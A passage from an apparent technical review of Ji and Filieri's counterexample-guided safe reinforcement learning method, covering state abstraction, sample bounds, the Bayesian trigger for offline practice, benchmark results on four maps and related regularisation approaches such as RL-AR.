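Repeated merging can also join regions that differ by more than ε. For example, suppose ε = 0.05 and three neighbouring regions have chances of 0, 0.04 and 0.06. The first two merge and, if the rover visited them equally often, the merged region gets a chance of 0.02. The third region is within 0.05 of that, so it merges too.

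These are the sizes Ji and Filieri report:

| Environment | Concrete states | Abstract states | f | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 64 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| HybridGrid | continuous | 41 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| MarsRover | continuous | 149 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

HybridGrid has the same layout as DiscreteGrid, which suits boxes, and its model needs only 11 more states even though its positions are continuous. MarsRover has by far the largest model, despite its looser settings.

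The frozen lake model hardly shrinks. On the slippery ice, the chance of falling in on the next move is always a multiple of 1/3, so squares beside a hole often differ from their neighbours by far more than 0.01. Noise in the counts probably also prevents some merges. Estimates for two squares with the same true chance of 1/3 typically differ by 0.01 or more until the agent has taken the action about 4,400 times in each. With less experience than that, mainly squares with no hole next to them can merge.

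Merging makes the model smaller but less accurate, because it averages over places that differ. In the example, the two merged strips carry the same immediate risk but different risks two moves ahead. From the strip between 15 and 20, "right" has a 0.75 probability of taking the rover past x = 20, where its next move could be fatal. From the strip between 10 and 15, this probability is 0.25. The merged region gets 0.5, which is too high for a rover at x = 12 and too low for one at x = 18.

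Such averages can distort the whole model's failure probability in either direction, as Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, the highest probability of reaching the target is 0.6. Grouping two states lowers it to 0.5, and grouping three raises it to 1. This matters for Ji and Filieri because a counterexample refutes the safety requirement only for the abstract model. The real environment may be safer, or it may contain a danger that is missing from the model.

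Schmidt and colleagues compare averaging with two alternatives. One stores the lowest and highest probability in each group, 0.25 and 0.75 for the merged strips, instead of the average. The other turns the model into a game in which an opponent chooses where in the region the agent is. Both produce a best case and a worst case, and the true value always lies between them. In experiments, the game mostly gave the narrower range. Averaging also often led to good policies, but it sometimes led to very bad ones without warning.

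Their way of choosing the groups requires the complete model, which an exploring agent doesn't have. Storing a range doesn't require it, so Ji and Filieri could do that whenever they merge two regions. But each end of the range would be estimated from fewer visits than the average is.

A model can also be shrunk without distortion. The algorithm of Szekeres and colleagues refines its regions while it explores the model, and they prove that the finished abstraction has exactly the same maximum failure probability as the original. In their better results, it reduced the number of states about threefold, for example from 67,741 to 24,837. Ji and Filieri's reduction on DiscreteGrid is more than a hundredfold. The models are too different for a fair comparison, but an exact method has to keep distinctions that an approximate one can drop. It also needs the environment's rules in advance.

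### How much experience the boxes need

Ji and Filieri prove in Proposition 1 that the share of safe states the model wrongly counts as unsafe will eventually fall below any chosen limit ū, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof relies on a theorem by Blumer and colleagues about learning the shape of a region from random labeled points.

The number of points needed depends on how flexible the shapes are. The theorem measures this by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the shapes can separate in every possible way. For boxes in the plane it is 4. If four points lie at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle, there is a box around any selection of them that leaves out the rest. This is impossible with five points, because the smallest box around all five has only four sides. Four of the points are therefore enough to determine that box, and any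 box around those four also contains the fifth.

For a union of s boxes, each of VC dimension v, Ji and Filieri arrive at a sufficient sample size of

max( (4/ū) · log(2/δ), (16 · v · s · log(3s)/ū) · log(13/ū) )

With 10 boxes, v = 4 and ū = δ = 0.05, the first term is only 426. The second is 16 · 4 · 10 · 4.907/0.05 · 8.022, or about 504,000. (The logarithms have base 2, as in Blumer and colleagues' paper.) The result depends heavily on the settings:

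| Boxes | Error limit ū | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 504,000 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 135,000 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 993,000 |

The 504,000 in the formula counts visited states, and each episode contains many of them. Ji and Filieri's agents ran for a few thousand episodes. Over 3,000 episodes, 168 steps each would be enough. This is plausible for MarsRover, where the parameter list gives a maximum of 3,000 iterations, apparently a cap on the steps in an episode. The amount of data is therefore not the main problem.

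A more serious problem is that the theorem requires independent points from one fixed distribution. The rover's next position is at most about 10 units from its last one, so 168 steps along one route give much less information about the map than 168 random points would. The distribution also changes, because the offline phases are meant to make the rover visit some places less often. Ji and Filieri argue that random exploration gives every reachable state some minimum probability of a visit. This ensures that the agent eventually visits them all, but it doesn't make the visits independent.

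Dividing a map into regions itself creates dependence between an agent's successive exits from a region. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a region A that contains two hidden positions. From position 1, the agent leaves for B with probability 0.6 and for C with probability 0.4. From position 2, the probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to position 1, and C to position 2. An agent that starts at position 1 leaves for B on both of its first two exits with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The overall probability that the second exit leads to B is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so if the exits were independent, the probability of leaving for B both times would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The exits depend on each other because the way the agent leaves A determines where it comes back in. The same is true of a rover,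 which starts near a region's left edge if it enters from the left.

Starre and colleagues also offer a repair for the transition probabilities. They replace the usual bound with one for martingales, sequences in which each error may depend on the earlier ones but still averages zero given what came before. With k abstract states and N uses of an action in a region, the estimates are off by more than t in total with probability at most

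2^k · exp(−N · t²/8)

The standard bound for independent samples has 2 in place of 8, so dependent samples require about four times as many. For MarsRover's 149 states, t = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, N is about 85,000 for each pair of region and action.

Even this would not be a guarantee for Ji and Filieri's model. The bound compares the estimates with an average over the positions the agent acted from, and that average shifts when the agent's policy changes. To show that the agent also performs well, Starre and colleagues assume that all positions in a region have similar probabilities of reaching every other region. Ji and Filieri's merging checks only the probabilities of reaching safe and unsafe land, so it joined the strips with 0.25 and 0.75.

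Proposition 1 has another gap. The theorem applies only to shapes that classify every point in the sample correctly, whereas Ji and Filieri allow their boxes to misclassify 5% or 15% of the safe ones. Blumer and colleagues point to other bounds for shapes that don't fit the data exactly, and a corrected proof could start from those.

None of this is needed on a grid, because an agent that never stops exploring eventually visits every reachable square, and the labels never change. By construction, the boxes then misclassify at most a share f of the safe squares, so it is enough to set f below ū. This is always possible if a box can be as small as one square. The proposition remains unproved for the Mars map because the map has infinitely many positions, although Ji and Filieri's experiments suggest that the boxes stabilize in practice. Ji and Filieri present the bound as an argument for eventual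 convergence and expect most applications to need far fewer samples.

### A safe passage that boxes can hide

The boxes can hide a safe passage even when the rover has unlimited experience. Suppose the rover has hit unsafe land at x = 3.9 and x = 4.7, on either side of one. With d = 1, the two boxes run from 3.4 to 4.4 and from 4.2 to 5.2. They overlap, so the model leaves out the passage, even if the rover drives through it safely. Ji and Filieri describe this case and recommend a smaller d. At d = 0.1, the first box ends at 3.95 and the second begins at 4.65, which leaves the passage open.

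In MarsRover, d is only 0.01, while a single move can cover 10 units. The rover could hardly use a gap narrower than d, so this version of the problem matters little. The tolerated error f is more worrying because it can let boxes cover much wider passages. Suppose the log has 1,000 safe points, of which 100 lie in a pass between two unsafe hills. At f = 0.15, the boxes may contain up to 150 safe points. The algorithm can then cover both hills and the pass with one box, and it does so because it chooses the fewest boxes allowed. At f = 0.05, the limit is 50 points, so the pass stays open, which a smaller d would not achieve.

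Ji and Filieri also suggest more flexible shapes, such as octagons, which can have diagonal edges. In the drawing above, a single diagonal strip where x and y both lie between 1.75 and 5.25 and differ by at most 0.5 covers all four unsafe points and none of the visited safe ones. Doing the same with boxes takes three of them. However, more flexible shapes take more computation.

A hidden pass is a problem if the best route leads through it, because in the offline phase the agent gets a penalty for entering the pass, as if it had driven into a hill. Ji and Filieri reply that their guidance only lowers an action's Q-value and never forbids the action, so the agent can still try the pass and find out that it is safe.

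This is true, but it may take a long time. If the agent picks a random direction 10% of the time, it takes each direction it doesn't prefer with probability 0.025. A pass that requires five such moves in a row has about a one in 100 million chance per attempt. Most passes would be easier, since the penalty doesn't necessarily change the preferred action at every step, and each safe crossing raises the Q-values again.

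However, the mistake can become harder to correct as the log grows. Safe crossings add points in the pass, and enough of them would push the large box over its limit and force the algorithm to split it. But if the penalty keeps the rover away, the 100 points in the pass become a smaller share of the log, and once the rover has collected 2,000 safe points, the large box satisfies even the stricter limit of 0.05.

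## The learning loop and its results in four test environments

The log, the abstract model and the counterexamples come together in a loop of online and offline phases. The agent starts with random Q-values, an empty log and an empty model, and repeats these steps until its learning converges:

1. The agent runs episodes in the real environment and updates its Q-values as usual. A statistical test tracks how often the episodes end in a violation.
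2. If the test finds that the agent fails too often, the online phase stops. The algorithm adds the new episodes to the log and updates the abstract model.
3. The solver extracts a counterexample from the model. The agent goes through a fixed number of simulated episodes inside it, receives a penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state, and updates its Q-values again.
4. The algorithm repeats step 3 with further counterexamples, up to a set maximum. It then resets the test, because the agent should now behave differently, and sends the agent back online.

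Online learning and practice update the same Q-values, and practice affects the agent's online behaviour only through those values. An agent that rarely fails never leaves step 1 and learns exactly as an ordinary Q-learning or DQN agent would.

### When the agent has failed too often

The test represents uncertainty about the agent's violation probability with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely. With this prior, the distribution after k violations in n episodes is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1).

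Suppose the agent on the frozen lake, where λ is 0.35, falls in during 22 of its first 50 episodes. The belief becomes Beta(23, 29), which has a mean of 23/52, or about 0.44. About 91.2% of this distribution lies above 0.35 and 8.8% below it, so the odds that the violation probability exceeds the limit are about 10.4 to 1. The test interrupts the agent when these odds exceed a threshold β. Ji and Filieri set β to 1 in all four environments, so a breach only has to be more likely than not. For 50 episodes at λ = 0.35, other thresholds would work out like this:

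| β | Violations needed to trigger an offline phase |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 10 | 22 |

Ji and Filieri call β a Bayes factor, a term that usually means something slightly different. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) defines it as the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Under the uniform prior, the odds that the violation probability is above 0.35 are 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.86 to 1. The Bayes factor excludes these prior odds, so for 22 falls, where β is 10.4, it is 10.4/1.86, or about 5.6. β equals the Bayes factor only if both hypotheses are equally likely before the data are seen, which is the case in which the formula in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) simplifies.

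In their main text, Ji and Filieri compare β with the odds. Their appendix calls the ratio a Bayes factor, but its formula also divides probabilities given the data, so the calculations here use the odds. The two measures differ more at λ = 0.2, where the uniform prior gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a breach before the first episode. Ten violations in 50 episodes are then enough for odds above 1, but a Bayes factor above 1 requires 13.

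Ten violations in 50 episodes is exactly the 20% that the designer allows, so false alarms are common at β = 1. An agent with a true violation probability of 15% has ten or more about 21% of the time. The belief changes after every further episode, which gives the test more chances to trigger by mistake.

To reduce false alarms, Ji and Filieri require 50 samples before the test can trigger. This delays the response when the agent is obviously failing. After five violations in five episodes, the odds of a breach at λ = 0.35 are already more than 500 to 1, but the agent must run another 45 episodes. Plain Q-learning fails on the frozen lake about two times in three, and at that rate the agent falls in about 33 times before its first offline phase. For a machine that is expensive to repair, a designer would probably choose a lower minimum, even though the first counterexamples would then be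 based on less recorded experience.

### Practising inside a counterexample

Each simulated episode begins at the real initial state. The algorithm finds the region of the abstract model that contains this state and looks up the action that the counterexample prescribes there. It samples the next region from the counterexample's transition probabilities, then searches the log for a real move that used the same action and led from the first region to the second. The agent updates its Q-values with that move. The episode continues until it reaches an unsafe state or a length limit.

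The agent therefore doesn't choose actions offline. Q-learning allows this because its update uses the best action in the next state, no matter which action comes next. If the log contains no suitable move, the algorithm discards the whole episode. This can happen when a box covers safe states and no recorded move leads from the neighbouring region into real danger.

Successive moves in a simulated episode may not connect. One may end at the western edge of a region and the next may start at the eastern edge, because the algorithm only checks that both points lie in the same region. Each update still uses a move that actually happened, so joining moves this way affects how often the agent trains on each one but can't introduce a move that the environment doesn't allow.

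The penalty is easiest to see on the frozen lake, where α is 0.1. According to Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, the documentation for the game's current version, reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and falling into a hole brings 0. Suppose the Q-value of "right" beside a hole is 0.5. A fall under these rules changes it to

0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.45

whereas a simulated fall with a penalty of −1 changes it to

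0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.35

After four simulated falls, each with a penalty, the value is just below zero, whereas after four falls without a penalty it is still 0.33. Under the standard rules, an agent that falls into a hole gets the same reward as one that wanders until time runs out, so without the simulated penalty it would learn to avoid holes only because falling in ends its chance of reaching the goal.

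The penalty can also affect the Q-values of earlier squares, since these depend on the best action at the next square. If the next square still has a good action, the earlier values barely change, as a designer would want. Ji and Filieri specify only the penalty for unsafe states, and the other simulated steps presumably have a reward of 0.

Practice of this kind exaggerates the danger. A simulated episode would always end in an unsafe state if it could run for long enough, because the counterexample leaves out the transitions that lead to safety. On the two-square strip with "right" as the only action, the smallest counterexample at λ = 0.35 omits the slide from s1 into the goal. For the remaining outcomes to add up to 1, the simulated agent must fall in with probability 1/2 and stay at s1 with probability 1/2. With a penalty of −1 and γ = 0.9, its Q-value then approaches the solution of

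Q = 1/2 · (−1) + 1/2 · 0.9 · Q

which is about −0.91. On the real strip, where the goal brings 1 and a fall brings 0, the correct value is about 0.48. A single counterexample is enough to cause nearly the whole drop, because Ji and Filieri run 100 simulated episodes in each one on the frozen lake. If a risky move is nonetheless worth taking, the agent has to rediscover this online.

### Four maps and three baselines

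All four test environments are flat maps on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. DiscreteGrid comes from LCRL, a software tool for learning tasks written in logic (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022). The agent has to visit one goal and then a second one without entering an unsafe area, and 15% of its moves go in a random direction. The layout is probably the one in an example from the tool's documentation, which has 40 × 40 squares, two unsafe blocks of 8 × 8 squares, a large first goal in the middle and a smaller second goal in a corner. Ji and Filieri's 3,200 states are presumably these 1,600 squares counted twice, once for before the agent reaches the first goal and once for after.

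The unsafe blocks would then cover only 8% of the map. But an episode can last up to 5,000 steps, and an agent that doesn't yet know where the goals are has plenty of time to stumble into one of the blocks.

HybridGrid has the same layout but uses continuous positions, and each move covers a random distance averaging 2 units. FrozenLake8x8 is the full version of the slippery lake. In MarsRover, the agent has to reach one of several targets in Melas Chasma. *Logically-Constrained Neural Fitted Q-Iteration* placed these targets on recurring slope lineae, dark streaks that appear seasonally on Martian slopes.

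The first two baselines are plain Q-learning on the discrete maps and DQN on the continuous ones. The third is LCRL, which Ji and Filieri ran only on the discrete maps. The user writes the task in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events, such as "reach the first goal, then the second, and never enter an unsafe state". LCRL converts this formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records how much of the task the agent has completed. The agent earns rewards for making progress through the automaton. If it violates the formula, the automaton enters a state it can't leave, and the agent can earn no more rewards in that episode.

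Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, proved that in a finite MDP, maximising this reward eventually maximises the probability of completing the task. Their guarantee concerns the policy at the end of learning, and the tool's own evaluation also measures success after training. On three frozen lakes with 120 to 1,600 states, Hasanbeig and colleagues report estimated success probabilities between 0.95 and 0.97, against true maxima between 0.97 and nearly 1. These figures don't include falls during training.

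LCRL is therefore a rather weak baseline for safe exploration. Hasanbeig (2020), in *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, points out that most physical systems must not visit unsafe states, because they may break before any meaningful exploration happens. The thesis covers safe exploration in a separate chapter, which includes a Pac-Man experiment where the agent can observe an area around it. Ji and Filieri's agent can't observe its surroundings this way, so a direct comparison with the method in that chapter would not have been fair either.

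Ji and Filieri use DQN as the only baseline on the continuous maps, HybridGrid and MarsRover. They leave out LCRL because its version for continuous states trains entirely offline on randomly sampled data. LCRL also has a version based on the deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm, but Hasanbeig and colleagues use it for continuous actions, whereas this rover chooses among four directions.

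### Safety and reward

Ji and Filieri ran each method ten times without giving the agent any prior information. The discount factor was 0.9 throughout. "Guided" stands for their own method:

| | DiscreteGrid | FrozenLake8x8 | HybridGrid | MarsRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit λ | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate α | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Safety rate, Q-learning or DQN | 0.299 | 0.339 | 0.548 | 0.681 |
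| Safety rate, LCRL | 0.387 | 0.401 | – | – |
| Safety rate, guided | 0.572 | 0.443 | 0.687 | 0.775 |
| Reward, Q-learning or DQN | 0.924 | 0.55 | 0.753 | 0.947 |
| Reward, LCRL | 0.99 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Reward, guided | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The guided agent had the highest safety rate on every map. Its largest gain was on DiscreteGrid, where a few boxes describe the dangers almost perfectly. The frozen lake was harder because the ice makes the result of each move so uncertain. The agent needed more experience there before the counterexamples became useful, and its failures triggered offline phases more often than on the other maps.

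Reward didn't fall on the first three maps. In MarsRover it fell about 9%, from 0.947 to 0.86. Ji and Filieri find this unsurprising, since an agent that explores more safely may explore less speculatively and take longer to find the best policy. Another possible cause is that the model of this map is looser, and its boxes can hide safe passages.

### What the 40.3% measures

The abstract states that the method reduces safety violations by an average of 40.3% compared with Q-learning and DQN, and by 29.1% compared with previous work. Ji and Filieri repeat this wording in the published conference version. But the introduction of the extended version describes the same percentages as increases in the safety rate, and the results show that this is the correct description:

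| Environment | Violation rate, baseline | Violation rate, guided | Rise in safety rate | Fall in violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.701 | 0.428 | 91.3% | 38.9% |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.661 | 0.557 | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| HybridGrid | 0.452 | 0.313 | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| MarsRover | 0.319 | 0.225 | 13.8% | 29.5% |
| Average | | | 40.3% | 28.7% |

Violations fell by about 29% on average. This percentage differs from the rise in the safety rate because the two divide the same change by different starting rates. On DiscreteGrid, the safety rate rose by 0.273, which is 91% of its starting value of 0.299 but only 39% of the starting violation rate of 0.701. This map accounts for most of the average percentage rise in the safety rate, and the average rise on the other three is 23%.

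The comparison with LCRL has the same problem. The safety rate was 47.8% higher than LCRL's on DiscreteGrid and 10.5% higher on the frozen lake, which average to the 29.1% in the abstract. Violations were 30.2% and 7.0% lower, or about 19% on average.

A drop of 29% is still useful. MarsRover has the smallest rise in safety rate of the four environments, but it does about as well as HybridGrid in the number of accidents avoided, despite having terrain that boxes can't fit.

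### Below the target on every map

The safety requirement allows a violation probability of at most λ, so the target safety rate is 1 − λ, which is 0.65 on the frozen lake and 0.8 elsewhere. The guided agent missed the target on every map, with safety rates of 0.443 on the frozen lake, 0.572 on DiscreteGrid, 0.687 on HybridGrid and 0.775 on MarsRover.

The rates include the early episodes, before the agent knew where the dangers were, so a low rate doesn't mean that the agent was still unsafe when training ended. Suppose an agent stays safe in only 10% of its first 1,000 episodes and in 85% of all later ones. It meets a target of 0.8 from episode 1,001 onwards, but its rate over the first 3,000 episodes is 0.6, and its overall rate doesn't reach 0.8 until episode 15,000.

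Something similar probably happened on DiscreteGrid. Ji and Filieri report that the agent passed the target much sooner with their method than with the others and needed no offline phases after the first 1,000 episodes. On the continuous maps, part of the early failure comes from DQN itself, which, according to the parameter list, collects 10,000 steps on HybridGrid and 1,000 on MarsRover before it starts learning.

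The accident rate over the whole run is the right measure for someone who bears the consequences of the accidents, because an early crash does as much harm as a late one. A designer who wants to know whether the finished agent meets the requirement needs the rate over the last few hundred episodes or, better, a test of the final policy with exploration switched off. The table of results includes neither, though the plots show how the accumulated rate changes during training.

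### Solving time and sensitivity to settings

Extracting counterexamples took little time on these maps. Ji and Filieri used Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory. The times are averages with standard deviations:

| Environment | Solving time in seconds | Counterexamples per offline phase | Simulated episodes in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.08 ± 0.06 | 6 | 50 |
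| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.71 ± 0.98 | 11 | 100 |
| HybridGrid | 2.31 ± 3.94 | 19 | 50 |
| MarsRover | 3.87 ± 4.07 | 21 | 50 |

If these are times per counterexample, the computer needs about 80 seconds per MarsRover phase when it solves the problems one at a time, and less when it solves several at once. This computing time is negligible compared with the cost of a damaged vehicle. The times don't depend only on the number of states. HybridGrid took three times as long as the frozen lake, although its model has fewer abstract states (41 versus 50). The large standard deviations mean that some problems took far longer than average. For larger models, Ji and Filieri suggest accepting counterexamples that are not quite minimal.

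They also varied the settings on the frozen lake. The first experiment changed the size of the penalty and the number of simulated episodes in each counterexample. Each entry below gives the safety rate and then the reward:

| Simulated episodes | Penalty −0.1 | Penalty −0.5 | Penalty −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.05% / 0.595 | 42.26% / 0.614 | 44.5% / 0.592 |
| 50 | 45.5% / 0.59 | 43.05% / 0.67 | 40.4% / 0.549 |
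| 100 | 44.35% / 0.59 | 44.8% / 0.57 | 45.8% / 0.619 |

A penalty ten times as large made no consistent difference, probably because Q-values are tiny over most of the lake. The shortest route to the goal takes 14 moves, so at γ = 0.9 the discounted reward is about 0.25 at the start even if the agent never slips. If the trip takes 50 moves, the discounted reward is less than 0.01, and a penalty of −0.1 already outweighs it. More practice helped slightly, raising the average safety rate from 43.3% with 20 simulated episodes to 45.0% with 100.

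The differences look small, but the guided agent's lead over LCRL on this map is also small, at 44.3% to 40.1%. The lead nearly disappears in the worst cell of the table. With β = 10, which makes the test slow to react, the guided agent fell behind LCRL. Its safety rate was 39.6%, 37.7% or 36.8%, with lower rates when the algorithm checked the test less often. All three rates are still above plain Q-learning's 33.9%. The guided agent beat Q-learning on the lake under every reported setting, but its advantage over LCRL depended on tuning.

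Ji and Filieri warn that if the trigger is too sensitive, frequent offline phases use more computation and can make the agent over-cautious, because the penalties also discourage reasonable risks. With a very small β, the agent may explore only safe regions and never reach its goal. This could begin with the threshold of 0.1 in the earlier table, where 13 falls in 50 episodes would trigger more offline practice even though that rate of 26% is well within the limit of 35%.

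The experiments don't test such low thresholds. With β = 10, the reward was highest (0.708) when checks were most frequent and lowest (0.521) when they were rarest. In this range, at least, more frequent checks didn't make the agent too cautious to reach the goal.

### Comparisons that are missing

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the counterexamples. On the frozen lake, an average offline phase consists of 11 counterexamples with 100 simulated episodes each, which gives the guided agent about 1,100 episodes of practice that tabular Q-learning doesn't get. The guided agent also receives a penalty that isn't part of the game's standard rewards.

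The reported baselines lack two simple controls that would separate these effects. One is a Q-learning agent that gets the same penalty for real falls. The other is an agent that replays the logged episodes that ended in a violation, with the same penalty and number of updates but without a model or a solver. If the second control did as well as the guided agent, the model checking would be unnecessary.

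The objection is weaker on the continuous maps because the DQN baseline there already replays past moves, and violations still fell by about 30%. But DQN picks these moves at random, so the drop could still come from training on failures more often rather than from the counterexamples themselves.

Ji and Filieri also don't test more recent safe-learning methods, explaining that most of them need prior knowledge that their agent doesn't have. They mention but don't test one method that works without a known model, a safety critic that learns from an offline dataset to filter out actions that are probably unsafe.

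The maps are small. All the experiments use two-dimensional positions and four actions, and none involves a physical robot or camera input. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested LCRL on a Pac-Man game with 4,251,000 states, more than a thousand times as many as DiscreteGrid has. Boxes around unsafe points may still work with a handful of coordinates, but two images of the same cliff can differ in thousands of pixels, so a box around one would do little to identify the other as unsafe.

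Ji and Filieri call their evaluation preliminary. Their published code passed the artifact evaluation at the QEST 2023 conference, so other researchers can run the missing controls. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, which also includes experiments on Frozen Lake, provides some separate evidence for learning from counterexamples. In its method, a verification tool acts as an expert and corrects the neural network when its policy fails, which cut the number of training episodes by up to 70%. The method is too different to count as a replication, because it uses counterexamples to correct the policy directly and not to define a small world for the agent to practise in.

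## From offline training to online exploration: regularisation based on beliefs

Simulated failures in the offline phase lower the agent's Q-values before it returns to the real environment. The mismatch between those simulations and what the agent then encounters is the offline-to-online shift. Researchers mostly study this shift in agents that first learn from a fixed dataset, which tend to overestimate the values of actions rarely recorded in it. In Ji and Filieri's loop, offline training mostly causes the opposite error, making risky actions look worse than they are.

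Belief-based regularisation is one way to manage the shift from offline training to online exploration. The agent stays close to a reference, such as its offline estimate or a cautious controller, wherever it is uncertain, and this regularisation weakens as the agent gathers evidence online.

Ji and Filieri don't use a belief-based regulariser. The only belief in their method is the Beta distribution over the violation probability, which determines when practice starts and has no effect on the Q-values. They mention two remedies from offline reinforcement learning, keeping the new policy close to the one that collected the data and lowering values where the data are sparse, but their algorithm includes neither.

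### Where the shift comes from

The largest source of error is that a counterexample leaves out the transitions to safety. On the two-square strip of the frozen lake, suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1 both online and in simulation, and there is no discounting. At s1, "right" is equally likely to end in the goal or in the hole, so its true value is 0, but the agent learns a value of −1 in simulation. If the agent could also give up at s1 for a reward of −0.2, it would now do so, although "right" is the better choice.

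A milder source is that the simulation joins moves recorded under all the agent's earlier policies. Suppose the Mars rover has learned to enter a region from the west and turn back at once. A simulated episode can continue from the region's eastern edge with a move the rover recorded when it still wandered. The rover then practises in a place its current policy never visits. This does little harm with a Q-table, because each update changes only one entry.

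A neural network does not store each value separately, so changing one can change others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of any change in the value at a position beside a ridge carries over to a safe position nearby. The value beside the ridge starts at 0.4 and the safe one at 0.5. Practice in the simulation lowers the first to −1, a drop of 1.4, so the second drops by 1.12 to −0.62, although the safe position never appeared in the simulation. Later training on safe moves can also raise the value beside the ridge again, a kind of forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong.

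Agents that start from a fixed dataset have a related problem. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, a later version of *Marvel* (2024), shows that standard methods for moving from offline to online learning work poorly under safety constraints, partly because costs are sparse in the offline data, which leads to wrong Q-values. In a counterexample, by contrast, violations are far too common. *Marvel* realigns the Q-values with the online objective before online learning begins. Ji and Filieri's agent could similarly replay ordinary moves from its log, including the successful ones, at the end of each offline phase. On the strip, this would bring the value of "right" back towards 0.

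### How uncertainty sets the strength of the pull

A simple regulariser blends the offline estimate with the average result of n online visits:

Q = k/(k + n) · Q_offline + n/(k + n) · Q_online

The number k sets how many visits it takes for the online evidence to count as much as the offline estimate. On the strip, Q_offline is −1, and Q_online is 0 if the visits turn out exactly as expected:

| Online visits | Blended value, k = 10 | Blended value, k = 1 |
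|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| 90 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

This formula is an illustration, not a published method for counterexample-guided agents, but it has a standard justification. If the agent's belief about the true value is a normal distribution with mean Q_offline and variance τ², and individual results vary around the true value with variance σ², then the mean of the updated belief is exactly this blend, with k = σ²/τ².

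The justification also shows when k is too large. A visit to s1 eventually brings 1 or −1 with equal probability, so σ² is 1, and k = 10 gives a τ of about 0.32. The true value of 0 is then more than three standard deviations from the offline estimate, so under the agent's belief that value is almost impossible. A simulation of only failures doesn't justify that much confidence. With k = 1, the true value is one standard deviation from the estimate.

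In Q-learning without a regulariser, the influence of the offline estimate shrinks at a fixed rate, because each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old value. Ignoring moves that leave the agent in place, the offline estimate's share of the value at α = 0.1 is 35% after ten updates and less than 0.01% after 90. On DiscreteGrid, where Ji and Filieri set α to 0.9, a single online move replaces 90% of the offline estimate for that action. A regulariser would slow this loss where the agent has little other evidence.

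### Beliefs about different things

The word "belief" covers several kinds of uncertainty, and they support different decisions:

| Belief about | Question on the frozen lake |
|---|---|
| Violation probability | How often do the agent's attempts end in a hole? |
| Dynamics | Where does "right" lead from s1? |
| Safety function | How dangerous is s1? |
| Current state | Is the agent on s0 or on s1? |

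A belief about the violation probability is a distribution over one number for the whole agent. It can trigger an offline phase, but it can't set a different regularisation strength for each state, because it contains no information about where the agent fails.

A belief about the dynamics can do this. ActSafe, an algorithm by As, Sukhija and colleagues, uses one to plan optimistically about the unknown dynamics, so that it explores, but pessimistically about the safety constraints. Wendl and colleagues apply the same kind of pessimism when they decide to fall back on a prior policy. The belief can also be about a safety function instead of the dynamics, as it was for Turchetta and colleagues' rover, so that the danger of each state is estimated directly.

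The belief state in the last row of the table is for a different problem, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent can't see which state it is in. It is a probability distribution over the possible states, and it changes with every move, even if the agent knows the environment perfectly. The other three rows concern lasting facts about the environment or the agent's policy, which the agent becomes more certain of with experience. Ji and Filieri's agent always knows its state, so it doesn't need a belief state.

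### A safe controller whose influence fades

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) uses a controller as the reference instead of a Q-value. Its algorithm, RL-AR, is for systems in which even the first failure is unacceptable, such as insulin dosing.

Two components propose an action at every step. One is a model predictive controller, which uses an estimated model of the environment to plan several steps ahead and accepts only plans that stay within known safety limits. The other is a reinforcement learning agent that learns from the real environment. RL-AR carries out a weighted average of the two proposals:

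a = w(s) · a_safe + (1 − w(s)) · a_learned

The weight w(s) depends on the state and starts close to 1. If the controller proposes 2 units of insulin and the learner proposes 6, the patient gets 2.4 units at w = 0.9 and 4 units at w = 0.5.

Tian and colleagues prove that this average is a form of regularisation. For a single dose, it is the value of a that minimises

(a − a_learned)² + w/(1 − w) · (a − a_safe)²

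The second term counts nine times as much as the first at w = 0.9 and one ninth as much at w = 0.1. As w approaches 1, the pull towards the safe controller grows without limit.

RL-AR adjusts w(s) to maximise the estimated Q-value of the combined action. If the learner converges to a unique optimal policy, the best weight is 0 and the controller's influence disappears. The weight is not strictly a belief, because RL-AR never computes how uncertain it is about a state. Tian and colleagues instead rely on the fact that RL-AR trains on random samples of past moves. States that it visits often therefore shape the weight more, and the weight in rarely visited states tends to stay near its starting value. But a neural network computes the weight, so training on familiar states could also lower it in unfamiliar ones, as in the ridge example. RL-AR has no mechanism that specifically prevents this.

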